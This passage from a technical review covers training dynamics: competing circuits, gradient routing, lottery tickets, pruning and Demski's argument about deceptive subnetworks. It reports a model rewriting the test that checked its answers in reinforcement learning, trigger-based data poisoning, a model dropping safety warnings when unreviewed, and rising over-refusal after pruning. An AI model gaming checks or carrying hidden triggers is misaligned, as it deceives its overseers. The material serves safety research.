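The surviving circles also depend on each other. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a network, it could not do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero. One perfect circle would be enough in principle, but it separates neighboring answers poorly. If a candidate answer's score is the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, then on the circle of frequency 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbor scores 0.994. The best wrong answer's average score over the circles of frequency 1, 8 and 20 is only 0.72. Two circles were enough when the researchers started the network with only its two strongest eventual winners. When they started it with two random circles, at least three survived.

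Ding and colleagues could describe the first 1,000 steps with linear equations in which each circle's growth depends on the signals of a few others. Some pairs of circles slowed each other down, while others helped each other.

More circles survived as the embedding widened from 16 to 128 values per number. Increasing weight decay reduced the number of survivors, and without any decay, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalize. The standard setting used strong decay, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.5. These shrink an unused weight by half a percent per step, which leaves 0.7 percent of it after 1,000 steps and effectively nothing after 30,000. The losing circles left no usable remnant in this experiment, but competition alone did not erase them.

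### Grokking: a few neurons replace a thousand

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied competition between two kinds of solution, one that mostly memorizes the training examples and one that computes the underlying rule. The late switch from the first to the second is an example of grokking.

The task was sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 values that are either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. It soon answered every training example correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100 percent.

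To see which neurons produced the answers at a given point in training, the researchers ranked all neurons by the size of their incoming weights. They then removed as many of the neurons with the smallest weights as they could without changing any prediction. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a dense subnetwork with many neurons. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

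Merrill and colleagues then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, they were on average about as large as the other neurons, so they could not have been identified by size. They then grew rapidly while the rest slowly shrank. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly before the jump and then died out. From the jump onward, the small group alone reproduced the full network's answers on new examples, while the remaining neurons became steadily worse at doing so.

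The timing suggests that weight decay causes the switch. The network was trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)y), where f(x) is the output and y the correct answer. This loss is zero for any example that the network gets right by a margin of at least 1. Once all the training examples reach that margin, only decay still changes the weights, and Merrill and colleagues attribute the switch to decay taking over at this point. A plausible mechanism is that decay keeps pulling margins below 1, and the resulting gradient most strongly rebuilds the neurons that add the most margin relative to the size of their weights. The growth of initially small neurons resembles the competition in Alternating Gradient Flows, except that here the decisive competition happens after the network has fitted its training data.

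The winning circuit was not the smallest possible. A network can compute the parity of three values with eight neurons, one for each combination of values. The researchers also worked out a six-neuron version, and a four-neuron version exists but never appeared in training.

Most of the losing circuit's neurons shrank toward zero. The comparison of predictions used only new examples, so it does not show how long the fading neurons could still reproduce the memorized answers. They may also have contained more than memorized answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. Before grokking addition, it solved about as many unseen problems as it would have by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer to the swapped problem. In division, where swapping doesn't work, it solved almost none. A circuit that eventually loses can therefore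 contain a partial rule, in this case that swapping the numbers in an addition problem doesn't change the answer.

Training accuracy stayed at 100 percent while one solution replaced the other, so Merrill and colleagues could not use it to detect the change. They could detect it by counting the neurons needed to reproduce the network's predictions, which required only the training data. That count fell by orders of magnitude at the same time as accuracy on new examples rose.

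### In-context learning that appears and then fades

A network can also lose an ability while its training scores stay good. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights, sometimes appears during training and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

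The experiment used a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward networks. Every input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image, the query, for the network to label. The query always showed the same character as one of the first two images. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label of the matching image or recall the label from its weights.

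Both methods give the right answer on the training inputs, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. The researchers built four test sets that can.

| Test | Change from the training inputs | What the test detects |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels of the two examples become 0 and 1 | Copying from the matching example |
| In-weights | Neither the query's character nor its label appears in the examples | Recall from the weights alone |
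| Constrained in-weights | The correct label appears, but not next to a matching image | Recall that may use the labels on display |
| Flip | The two examples swap labels | Copying scores 1 and recall scores 0 |

Copying appeared first and dominated the network's answers at its peak. Pure recall never rose much above chance. A hybrid strategy then replaced copying, in which the network uses its weights to recognize which of the two displayed labels belongs to the query. This hybrid strategy fails if the correct label isn't displayed.

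The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. Over that period the score on the flip test fell toward zero, which means recall increasingly determined the answer when the two strategies disagreed. The in-context test showed that the network could still copy. In the later part of this period, the in-context learning circuit still worked but was suppressed, and ordinary training inputs did not reveal it. It faded with further training.

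The two strategies share much of their circuitry. In the copying circuit, heads in layer 1 move information about each image into the label that follows it. Heads in layer 2 then find the label with information about an image like the query and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid circuit, the layer 1 heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that this turns each label into a typical representation of its character, which layer 2 can match to the query in the same way.

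They tested this account by combining weights from different moments of the same training run. First they replaced layer 2 in every earlier version of the network with its final version. Apart from a flat stretch at the start, the combined networks reproduced the whole rise and fall of in-context learning. Then they took layer 1 from one moment and paired it with later versions of layer 2. The network's behavior stayed as it was at that moment. Layer 2 had learned its role early and kept it, while the change in layer 1 switched the network from copying to recall.

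This sharing also helps to explain why in-context learning appears even though the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. When labels changed from one input to the next, so that only copying could work, a new network made hardly any progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the final layer 2 from the ordinary run, even though that layer was then serving the hybrid strategy. They repeated the experiment with versions of layer 2 from a network trained to use only the hybrid strategy. Copying emerged with versions saved between about 10 and 32 million training sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. The later ones had probably become too specialized.

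In this case, half of the losing circuit remains, and the winning circuit uses it. A search for idle units would miss this shared half, and deleting it would also break the winning circuit. The shared half also made the lost ability much easier to relearn, which is a different kind of risk from a complete but dormant circuit that a trigger could activate.

Singh and colleagues condensed the interaction into a small model with the loss

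(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors a, b, c and d stand for parts of circuits, and the asterisks mark their ideal values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a circuit has no effect if any of its parts is zero. Copying needs a, b and c, while the hybrid needs d, b and c. The shared parts b and c let each strategy help the other. The last term makes a and d compete by penalizing having both. The hybrid takes longer to learn because d has 160 entries and a has only 20.

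The constant μ determines the final outcome. If μ is positive, some loss remains even when copying is perfect, so training continues to build d and eventually drives a to zero. If μ is zero, no such loss remains, and the faster strategy persists.

This suggested a change to the data. In the original task, the query and its matching example were usually different drawings of the same character, which makes copying harder. When the researchers used the same image for both, in-context learning persisted in the small network instead of fading, with no change to the network's architecture or size. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward networks, but that comparison is less conclusive because in-context learning fades much more slowly in the larger model and had not disappeared completely even with the original data.

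### Gradient routing: choosing the winner in advance

If an early advantage can decide which units learn something, a developer could supply that advantage on purpose. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that does this. The network computes its outputs as usual, but during the update a mask controls which parts may learn from which examples. For each node v of the network, the modified error signal is

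∂̃L/∂v = Σ_u α_(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers all nodes u that receive input from v. The weights α can differ from one example to the next. If they are all 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on some connection, the example sends no learning signal back through it.

The researchers used the method to train a language model so that they could later remove a topic from it. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, they directed the learning from selected words mainly into the added neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

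More surprisingly, when the researchers labeled only some of the forest stories, the original neurons largely did not learn the topic from the unlabeled ones, even though those stories updated the whole model like any other story. Deleting the added neurons removed more of the topic than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. The method also made the model somewhat worse on all other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

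Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on the labeled examples first builds useful features in the chosen region. These features also respond to related unlabeled examples and reduce the model's error on them. Because less error remains, other neurons receive only a weak signal to learn the same thing. The theory describes the same competition to reduce a shared error, but here the developer chooses which units get the head start.

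A comparison with DEMix, an older method with separate experts for separate subjects, supports this explanation. In DEMix, only one expert per layer is active on any text. The forest expert was inactive on unlabeled forest stories, so it could not reduce the error on them, and the general expert learned the topic instead. Deleting the forest expert therefore removed the topic only if every forest story had a label. This agrees with what Saxe and colleagues found, that pathways that are never active together do not compete.

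Absorption can extend beyond the examples a developer picks. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined the learning for the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's activations. The words most closely aligned with this dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed none of them.

The researchers also routed 20 words related to virology into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology text. Brief retraining on general text restored most of the model's general ability. The researchers then trained it on two virology documents to see whether its virology knowledge would return. Its loss on virology text remained 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on general text.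 Leaving out the 20 routed words hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much learning leaks out of the chosen region. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the researchers deleted the reserved units, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. That amounts to about 0.7 percent of the unlabeled text leaking into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

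To study the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues switched off all masks in a trained model and measured the gradients from each language relative to the size of the weights. The reserved units received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, but the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both. If Spanish text had little effect on those other weights, one would expect its updates there to be clearly smaller than those from English. They suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, but they did not test this.

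In their other experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, routed what it learned about biology into a small region of the network, and deleted that region. They then retrained the model until it knew biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as a model needed if articles on biology and neighboring fields had been filtered out of its training data. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, retraining took only 13 million tokens. The knowledge RMU suppressed was still largely in the network, while deletion left about as little as filtering did. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 percent.

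Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured the ability left after deleting a module as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss. With half the labels missing, the model scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, against 0.85 for a model trained without the labeled texts. The score is not the share of knowledge that survived, because general language skills can lift a model well above zero on a subject it never trained on. In an earlier test on children's stories, a perfectly filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen. Roland and colleagues attribute their result to absorption but list direct tests of this as future work.

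The evidence from post-training is weaker. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of neurons to the open model Qwen3-8B and trained it with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected only one form of cheating, and only the second set of neurons learned from the attempts it flagged. The model cheated on up to 38 percent of puzzles during training. Deleting the second set at the end reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. When both sets learned from every attempt, deleting one still left cheating on about 22 percent of puzzles, so the selective training was responsible for the difference.

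Absorption is not the most likely explanation here, because the forms of cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common during training. A model that already earns full reward by cheating one way has little to gain from discovering another. In smaller experiments, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and the method still reduced it. Even then, the second set of neurons may have made cheating so likely that the first set learned very little from further examples. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues report, possibly because they added new neurons to a frozen, fully trained model, which already contained features that either set could use.

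Localization can fail in two ways. Ward and colleagues note that useful skills may also develop in the region marked for deletion and disappear with it. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that if the region is too small to hold the knowledge, some of that knowledge would end up in the rest of the network.

These experiments show that a developer can use masks to concentrate a capability in a small, known part of a network, but not that the same thing happens in ordinary training, which doesn't use masks. If absorption also occurs without masks, a rare behavior should be learned mainly in and around the units that first became useful on related inputs. That would be a further reason to look for rare behaviors in heavily used units rather than rarely used ones.

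### What carries over to large models

The disappearance of the losing circles is the result least likely to carry over to language models. Weight decay shrank an unused weight by a factor of e^150 over the modular addition runs, but by only e^3 in the earlier example with typical language-model settings, which left about 5 percent of the weight. Ding and colleagues found that every circle survived when they turned weight decay off, so a language model could plausibly keep remnants of circuits that these small networks lost completely.

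Parity and modular addition are also unusually clean tasks. Each has a single rule, and researchers could work out the possible solutions by hand. A language model learns a huge number of overlapping skills, and nobody can list the rival circuits in advance. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the growth of a few neurons may also play a role when large models acquire new abilities. They cite earlier findings that a small set of very large weights dominates the predictions of pretrained language models. However, large weights in a finished model do not show that circuits competed, and tracking such competition would require many saved versions from training.

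Whether strategies share parts seems more likely to matter in large models, because they have many more skills that could use the same components. The bias toward shared pathways in the neural race model also suggests this. But Singh and colleagues traced the shared layer only in their two-layer networks. In the 12-layer model, they measured behavior and did not trace individual circuits.

Gradient routing has the most evidence from larger models. Roland and colleagues tested it while pretraining models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that deleted subjects became harder to recover as the models grew. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Ward and colleagues also applied routing while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, again with a single run per method. Anthropic, which collaborated on the removable modules, describes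 those results as preliminary and has not used the method in a production model. It is also unknown whether the modules would stay separate after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

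## Pruning experiments: the lottery ticket hypothesis and the subnetworks that lose

Researchers can prune a large network and measure what it can still do, even without knowing its circuits. Engineers routinely prune models to make them cheaper to run, removing the weights or units that a simple score ranks lowest. Many image classifiers keep nearly all their accuracy after losing 90 percent of their weights, but the deleted weights may still have had some effect. The best-known result in this field, the lottery ticket hypothesis, supports a much narrower claim than that they did nothing.

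### The original experiment

Engineers usually train a large network and prune it afterwards, because small networks of the pruned shape tend to reach lower accuracy when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting weights can make the difference. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
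2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset each remaining weight to its value in the copy, and train the smaller network.

They usually repeated the cycle, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each time. This leaves about 51 percent of the weights after three rounds, 21 percent after seven and less than 4 percent after fifteen. The smaller network starts training from m ⊙ θ₀, where θ₀ is the original network's starting weights and m is a mask with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight deleted. The smaller network is a winning ticket if it matches the original network's test accuracy without needing more training steps.

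The first test used a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21 percent of its weights, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network did. Accuracy peaked with 13.5 percent of the weights, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6 percent remained. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave larger gains, and one with 8.8 percent of its weights learned 3.5 times as fast as the full version.

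As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. With 21 percent of the digit classifier's weights remaining, the redrawn network took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. Its accuracy was below the unpruned network's at that size and smaller, while the winning ticket's did not fall below it until 2.9 percent. The pattern of connections therefore could not explain the result by itself. It did contribute in two of the convolutional networks, where moderate pruning maintained or improved accuracy even with redrawn weights.

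Frankle and Carbin separated this finding from a bolder conjecture, which they described as untested. The conjecture is that ordinary training works by finding a well-initialized subset of the weights and training it. Only the conjecture is about competition inside the full network. The experiment cannot confirm it because the mask is made after training. The mask shows which weights ended up large, but the deleted weights may have helped them grow.

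### Corrections for larger networks and better training

The original procedure fails on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The full network reached about 76.1 percent accuracy. The supposed winning ticket reached 73.7 percent, hardly better than the same mask with redrawn weights (73.4 percent) or a random mask (73.1 percent).

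The procedure worked again when researchers reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead of their random starting values. ResNet-50 needed five epochs of ordinary training first, about 5.5 percent of the full run. ResNet-20, a smaller network, needed less than 1 percent.

To explain the difference, the researchers trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error of every blend of the two results,

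αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

If the error stays within two percentage points of its starting level along this whole line, the order of the data no longer affects which region of solutions training ends in. Very sparse subnetworks matched the full network only if they passed this test, and in the larger networks they began to pass it only after some training. This agrees with Kleinman and colleagues' finding that interference matters most early in training. In a large network, the advantage a ticket preserves comes at least partly from early training, when all the weights are still present.

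*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) made a second correction, showing that many winning tickets had been compared with poorly trained full networks. With a low learning rate and 78 epochs of training, a full ResNet-20 reached 88.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ticket with under 9 percent of the weights reached 87.1 percent. Extending training to 160 epochs raised the full network to 89.6 percent but the ticket to only 87.4 percent. With a better learning rate, the full network reached 92.3 percent.

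Ma and colleagues then proposed a stricter definition. A ticket must match the full network trained at its best learning rate, and clearly beat both the same subnetwork with redrawn starting weights and an ordinary small network of the same size. They found no ticket that met this definition. In VGG-16, a subnetwork with about 9 percent of the weights matched the full network, but so did the version with redrawn weights, so the original starting weights gave it no advantage. Tickets did exist under a looser definition that compares them with a full network trained at the same, possibly poor, learning rate.

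### Subnetworks that work without training

The strong version of the hypothesis states that a sufficiently large random network already contains a subnetwork that can perform the task without training, so deleting the right weights is enough. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes the main evidence. Researchers found a subnetwork of a random, untrained Wide ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34. Others proved that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses the same question for the attention layers of transformers.

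Finding good subnetworks among random weights is less mysterious than it sounds, because the search for a mask uses labeled data, just as training does, and has an enormous number of masks to choose from. A network with 266,000 weights has 2^266,000 possible masks, a number with about 80,000 digits. The existence of a good subnetwork shows what a search could extract from the random weights, but not that the full network uses that subnetwork or that the subnetwork has any recognizable effect while the other weights are present.

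### The hypothesis and language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still accept the basic phenomenon, but few treat it as a practical method. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the evidence strongly favors the existence of tickets, but that attempts to find them before training have made little progress. They quote Frankle as no longer recommending lottery tickets as a research area. One obstacle is the compute required. Ma and colleagues calculate that reaching 90 percent sparsity takes 11 rounds of pruning, each with a full training run, which is infeasible for a large language model.

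Deleting the smallest weights also works badly in language models. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a perplexity of 27.6 on Wikipedia text for OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta. Deleting the smaller half of its weights raises this to 200. Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the activity of its input, deletes just as many weights but raises perplexity only to 39. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. With 90 percent of the weights gone, perplexity reaches about 6,500 under simple deletion and 80 under the best method tested, which prunes in stages and adapts the model along the way. None of these tests resets weights to earlier values, so they do not test the lottery ticket hypothesis, but they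 do show that a weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether it can be safely removed.

Some recent work on language models uses "ticket" differently, for a small set of weights that are trained while the rest stay fixed. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics and sorting problems, where a program can check the answers. Such training tends to change only a minority of the weights. The researchers allowed only a random 1 percent to change, at a higher learning rate. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried matched or beat training the whole model, though any two selections shared only about 0.5 percent of their combined weights. Performance dropped sharply when only about 0.01 percent of the weights could change.

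This experiment shows that many different small sets of weights are enough to adjust a pretrained model. But the other 99 percent of the weights stayed in place, and the model still used them. If anything, the experiment shows how much a model can do with weights that reinforcement learning doesn't change.

### What these results show about the losing weights

The lottery ticket experiments show that a small subnetwork can be sufficient, but this doesn't mean the rest of the network is inert. Frankle and colleagues found that random subnetworks of VGG-16 also trained to full accuracy as long as they kept more than about 17 percent of the weights. If someone divided that network's weights at random into five equal groups, each group should therefore be able to learn the task alone. Each would also count as unneeded whenever a different group was kept, but the five groups cannot all be inert.

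Retraining hides much of what the deleted weights did. If a weight helped to recognize cats, the remaining weights can learn to compensate in the next round, and the final accuracy won't show that the deleted weight ever contributed. Average accuracy also hides contributions that matter on only a few inputs. Losing an ability used on one test image in 500 lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin that most pruning studies treat as no loss. To find out what the deleted weights contributed, researchers have to look at the individual inputs on which a pruned network fails.

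### The inputs that pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They looked for classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. They also looked for individual images on which the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. For comparison, they tested quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with less precision. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 images:

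| Change to the network | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30 percent of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50 percent removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70 percent removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90 percent removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored as 16-bit numbers | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

The bottom row provides a baseline for the others. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers hardly affects accuracy, yet it changes the most common answer on about 2,000 images. Many of these are probably borderline images whose answer would change under almost any disturbance. A test with a 5 percent significance threshold also flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The numbers for 30 percent pruning are therefore close to what one would expect if pruning had no special effect, while those for 70 and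 90 percent are far higher. Among the affected classes, the average drop was much larger than the average gain, so pruning concentrated its damage on a few classes while the overall score fell only slightly.

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40 percent of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images. About 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. About 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Pruning therefore partly removes guesses about ambiguous images, but it also removes a real ability to make fine distinctions. Pruned networks also performed worse on blurred, noisy and otherwise unusual images.

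The evidence that pruning harms performance on hard examples is stronger than the evidence that it harms performance on rare ones. Hooker and colleagues describe the damage as falling on the long tail of less frequent examples. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text with two older language models, BERT and a recurrent network called BiLSTM, in 9,840 training runs. Except for the most frequent classes, each class's share of the affected texts was about the same as its share of all the texts. The affected texts were longer than average and contained more difficult words. In one reasoning test, removing half of BERT's weights and resetting the rest to their initial values, as in the lottery ticket procedure, changed its most common answer on 11 percent of sentence pairs. Removing nine tenths changed it on 30 percent.

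Tropeano and colleagues also report that the affected examples are unusually influential in training. They measure influence by the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer during training, so the measure again partly reflects how difficult an example is.

The same unevenness appears in larger models. *UniPruning* (2025) compares ways of removing two of every four neighboring weights from LLaMA2-13B. With the best method, accuracy fell from 79.0 to 75.4 percent on easy questions about everyday physical situations and from 48.5 to 37.1 percent on difficult science questions. Guessing would score about 50 percent on the easy questions and 25 percent on the difficult ones, so the model lost about an eighth of its advantage over guessing on the first set and nearly half on the second.

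### Redundant for one purpose, needed for another

Verbatim memory is a more direct example of rare behavior that depends on units that seem unneeded. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads. They kept its weights fixed and gave every head an on-off switch, then searched for settings that turned off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. The search turned off 729 heads, and perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

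The researchers had also collected 5,540 passages that the model could recite, meaning that it reproduced 32 tokens exactly when given the 32 before them. After they removed the 729 heads, it could recite only 473. They did not retrain the model, so retraining could not have caused the drop. As a group, those heads were dormant on Wikipedia by the definition used here, yet they contributed to a behavior that a Wikipedia benchmark would never reveal.

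Turning off 729 random heads left even fewer recited passages (330) but raised perplexity to 147, so that model had stopped working. Turning off the chosen heads is informative because the model stayed good at ordinary text without them. When the researchers used a different benchmark to choose the heads, they got a different set, and turning it off also removed most of the memories, so the first set was not a special memory store. The researchers conclude that memorization is spread across many heads.

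Each pruned model's language score comes only from the benchmark used to choose its heads, so the model may have lost abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Testing for exact recitation can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. If each token independently had a 93 percent chance of being right, the model would recite fewer than a tenth of 32-token passages exactly. The memories may therefore be damaged rather than gone. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found the same pattern when removing weights instead of heads. In the smallest model it tested, light pruning cut the share of memorized samples by more than three quarters, while perplexity rose by about an eighth.

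Pruning can therefore remove a hidden behavior that the user never knew about. Attackers can also plant a behavior that appears only after pruning.

### Pruning harmful behavior on purpose

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, tried to remove harmful behavior. They suspected that models trained to refuse harmful requests still contain subnetworks from pretraining that produce harmful answers, and they called these subnetworks unsafe tickets.

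Their method first collects safe and unsafe answers from the model itself. It then scores each weight w in the manner of Wanda, using the activity a of its input while the model writes its answer. The final score compares the two kinds of answer:

I = |w|·a_unsafe / (|w|·a_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight's own size appears above and below the line and nearly cancels, so the score mostly measures how much more active the weight's input is during unsafe answers. The method removes a tenth of the weights from the highest-scoring component, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until about 3 percent of the model's weights are gone.

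On Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8 to 1.17 percent. But the model also refused 46 percent of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 22.7 percent, and its general quality score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Removing 3 percent of the weights evenly across the model in one pass gave much worse results, with 11.2 percent unsafe answers and a quality score of 2.70, so the choice of weights mattered.

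These results do not establish that losing subnetworks survived training. The method selects weights whose inputs are especially active during harmful answers, which is almost the reverse of looking for idle ones. Si and colleagues also did not show that the removed weights could produce harmful answers on their own, or that they would train well from their starting values, so "ticket" is a loose analogy here. The pruned model processed unsafe prompts about as well as before, but it gave the first words of a harmful answer a lower probability and refused more often. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, still worked in up to 22 percent of attempts, down from about half. Pruning looks more like it shifted the balance between answering and refusing than like it removed a self-contained harmful circuit. In the terms used earlier, much of the harmful ability seems to have gone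 from weakly to strongly suppressed.

### Demski's argument that deceptive subnetworks exist from the start

If training picks a winner from subnetworks that are already there, some of those subnetworks might be dangerous. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, developed this thought in a 2021 essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The essay is concerned with systems that appear well behaved until a suitable moment and then change their behavior. Its argument runs as follows:

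1. Developers train a network with some ordinary procedure, T.
2. A clever enough person could design another procedure, T′, that produces nearly the same behavior on T's examples but harmful behavior on certain others.
3. According to some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network when T begins.
4. That ticket does well on T's examples, so nothing in T rejects it, and T may well find it.

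The network could then behave as if it had gone through T′, even though nobody used T′. Demski first devised the argument as an objection to strong forms of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was silly. The argument challenges safety proposals that assume a network is harmless at the start and try to keep it harmless at every step of training. If deceptive subnetworks exist at initialization, these proposals have no safe starting point.

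**A harmful twin procedure exists.** Experiments support this premise well. An attacker can add examples to the training data that link a trigger to a harmful response, without changing anything else. Kane and colleagues produced a mild case by training a model to drop its safety warnings when nobody would review its answers.

A commenter questioned the claim that the harmful ticket is already there, replying that T′ might make the ticket deceptive rather than find it that way. The commenter compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could condition you to commit murder on hearing a code word. In that sense the "ticket" for murder is in you now, but the ticket is just you, and you are not dangerous unless the conditioning takes place.

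The original experiments favor this reply. Frankle and Carbin's tickets cannot classify digits before training. They are only easy to train, and in larger networks they lack that advantage until training is under way. In a small model system, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, likewise found that winning tickets correspond to places where the random weights already lie near the codes that the trained network will use for its features. By analogy, a deceptive ticket would start with weights that T′ could easily make deceptive, which is a much weaker claim than deception at initialization.

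The strong lottery ticket hypothesis supports the premise literally, because a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate any target, including a deceptive one. But it also contains approximations of every harmless network of the same size, and each subnetwork works only after someone deletes the other weights, which ordinary training with T doesn't do.

Demski agreed that the brainwashing reply fits the original hypothesis but thought it fit another version less well. In that version, the tickets are small adjustments to all the weights at once instead of subnetworks. If the weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the trained network is approximately

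f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∂f(x, θ₀)/∂θ

Training then amounts to choosing the adjustment Δ from a space fixed at the start. That space contains both the solution T would reach and the one T′ would reach, so in this sense the harmful solution is available from the beginning.

**Ordinary training may find it.** The formula also shows why availability is not enough. Gradient descent builds Δ by adding up gradients from the training examples x_i, each multiplied by some coefficient c_i. For an input x* that contains the trigger, the output therefore changes by

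Σ_i c_i · K(x*, x_i)

where K is the neural tangent kernel, the overlap between the gradients for two inputs. If the trigger has little overlap with anything in T's data, T leaves the response to it close to whatever the random starting weights produced. T′ includes examples with the trigger, and these supply the missing push. It is true that nothing in T rejects the harmful solution, but nothing in T builds it either. This calculation holds only while the weights move little, and language models probably go well beyond that range. Even so, it shows that two solutions can fit the training data equally well without being equally likely outcomes.

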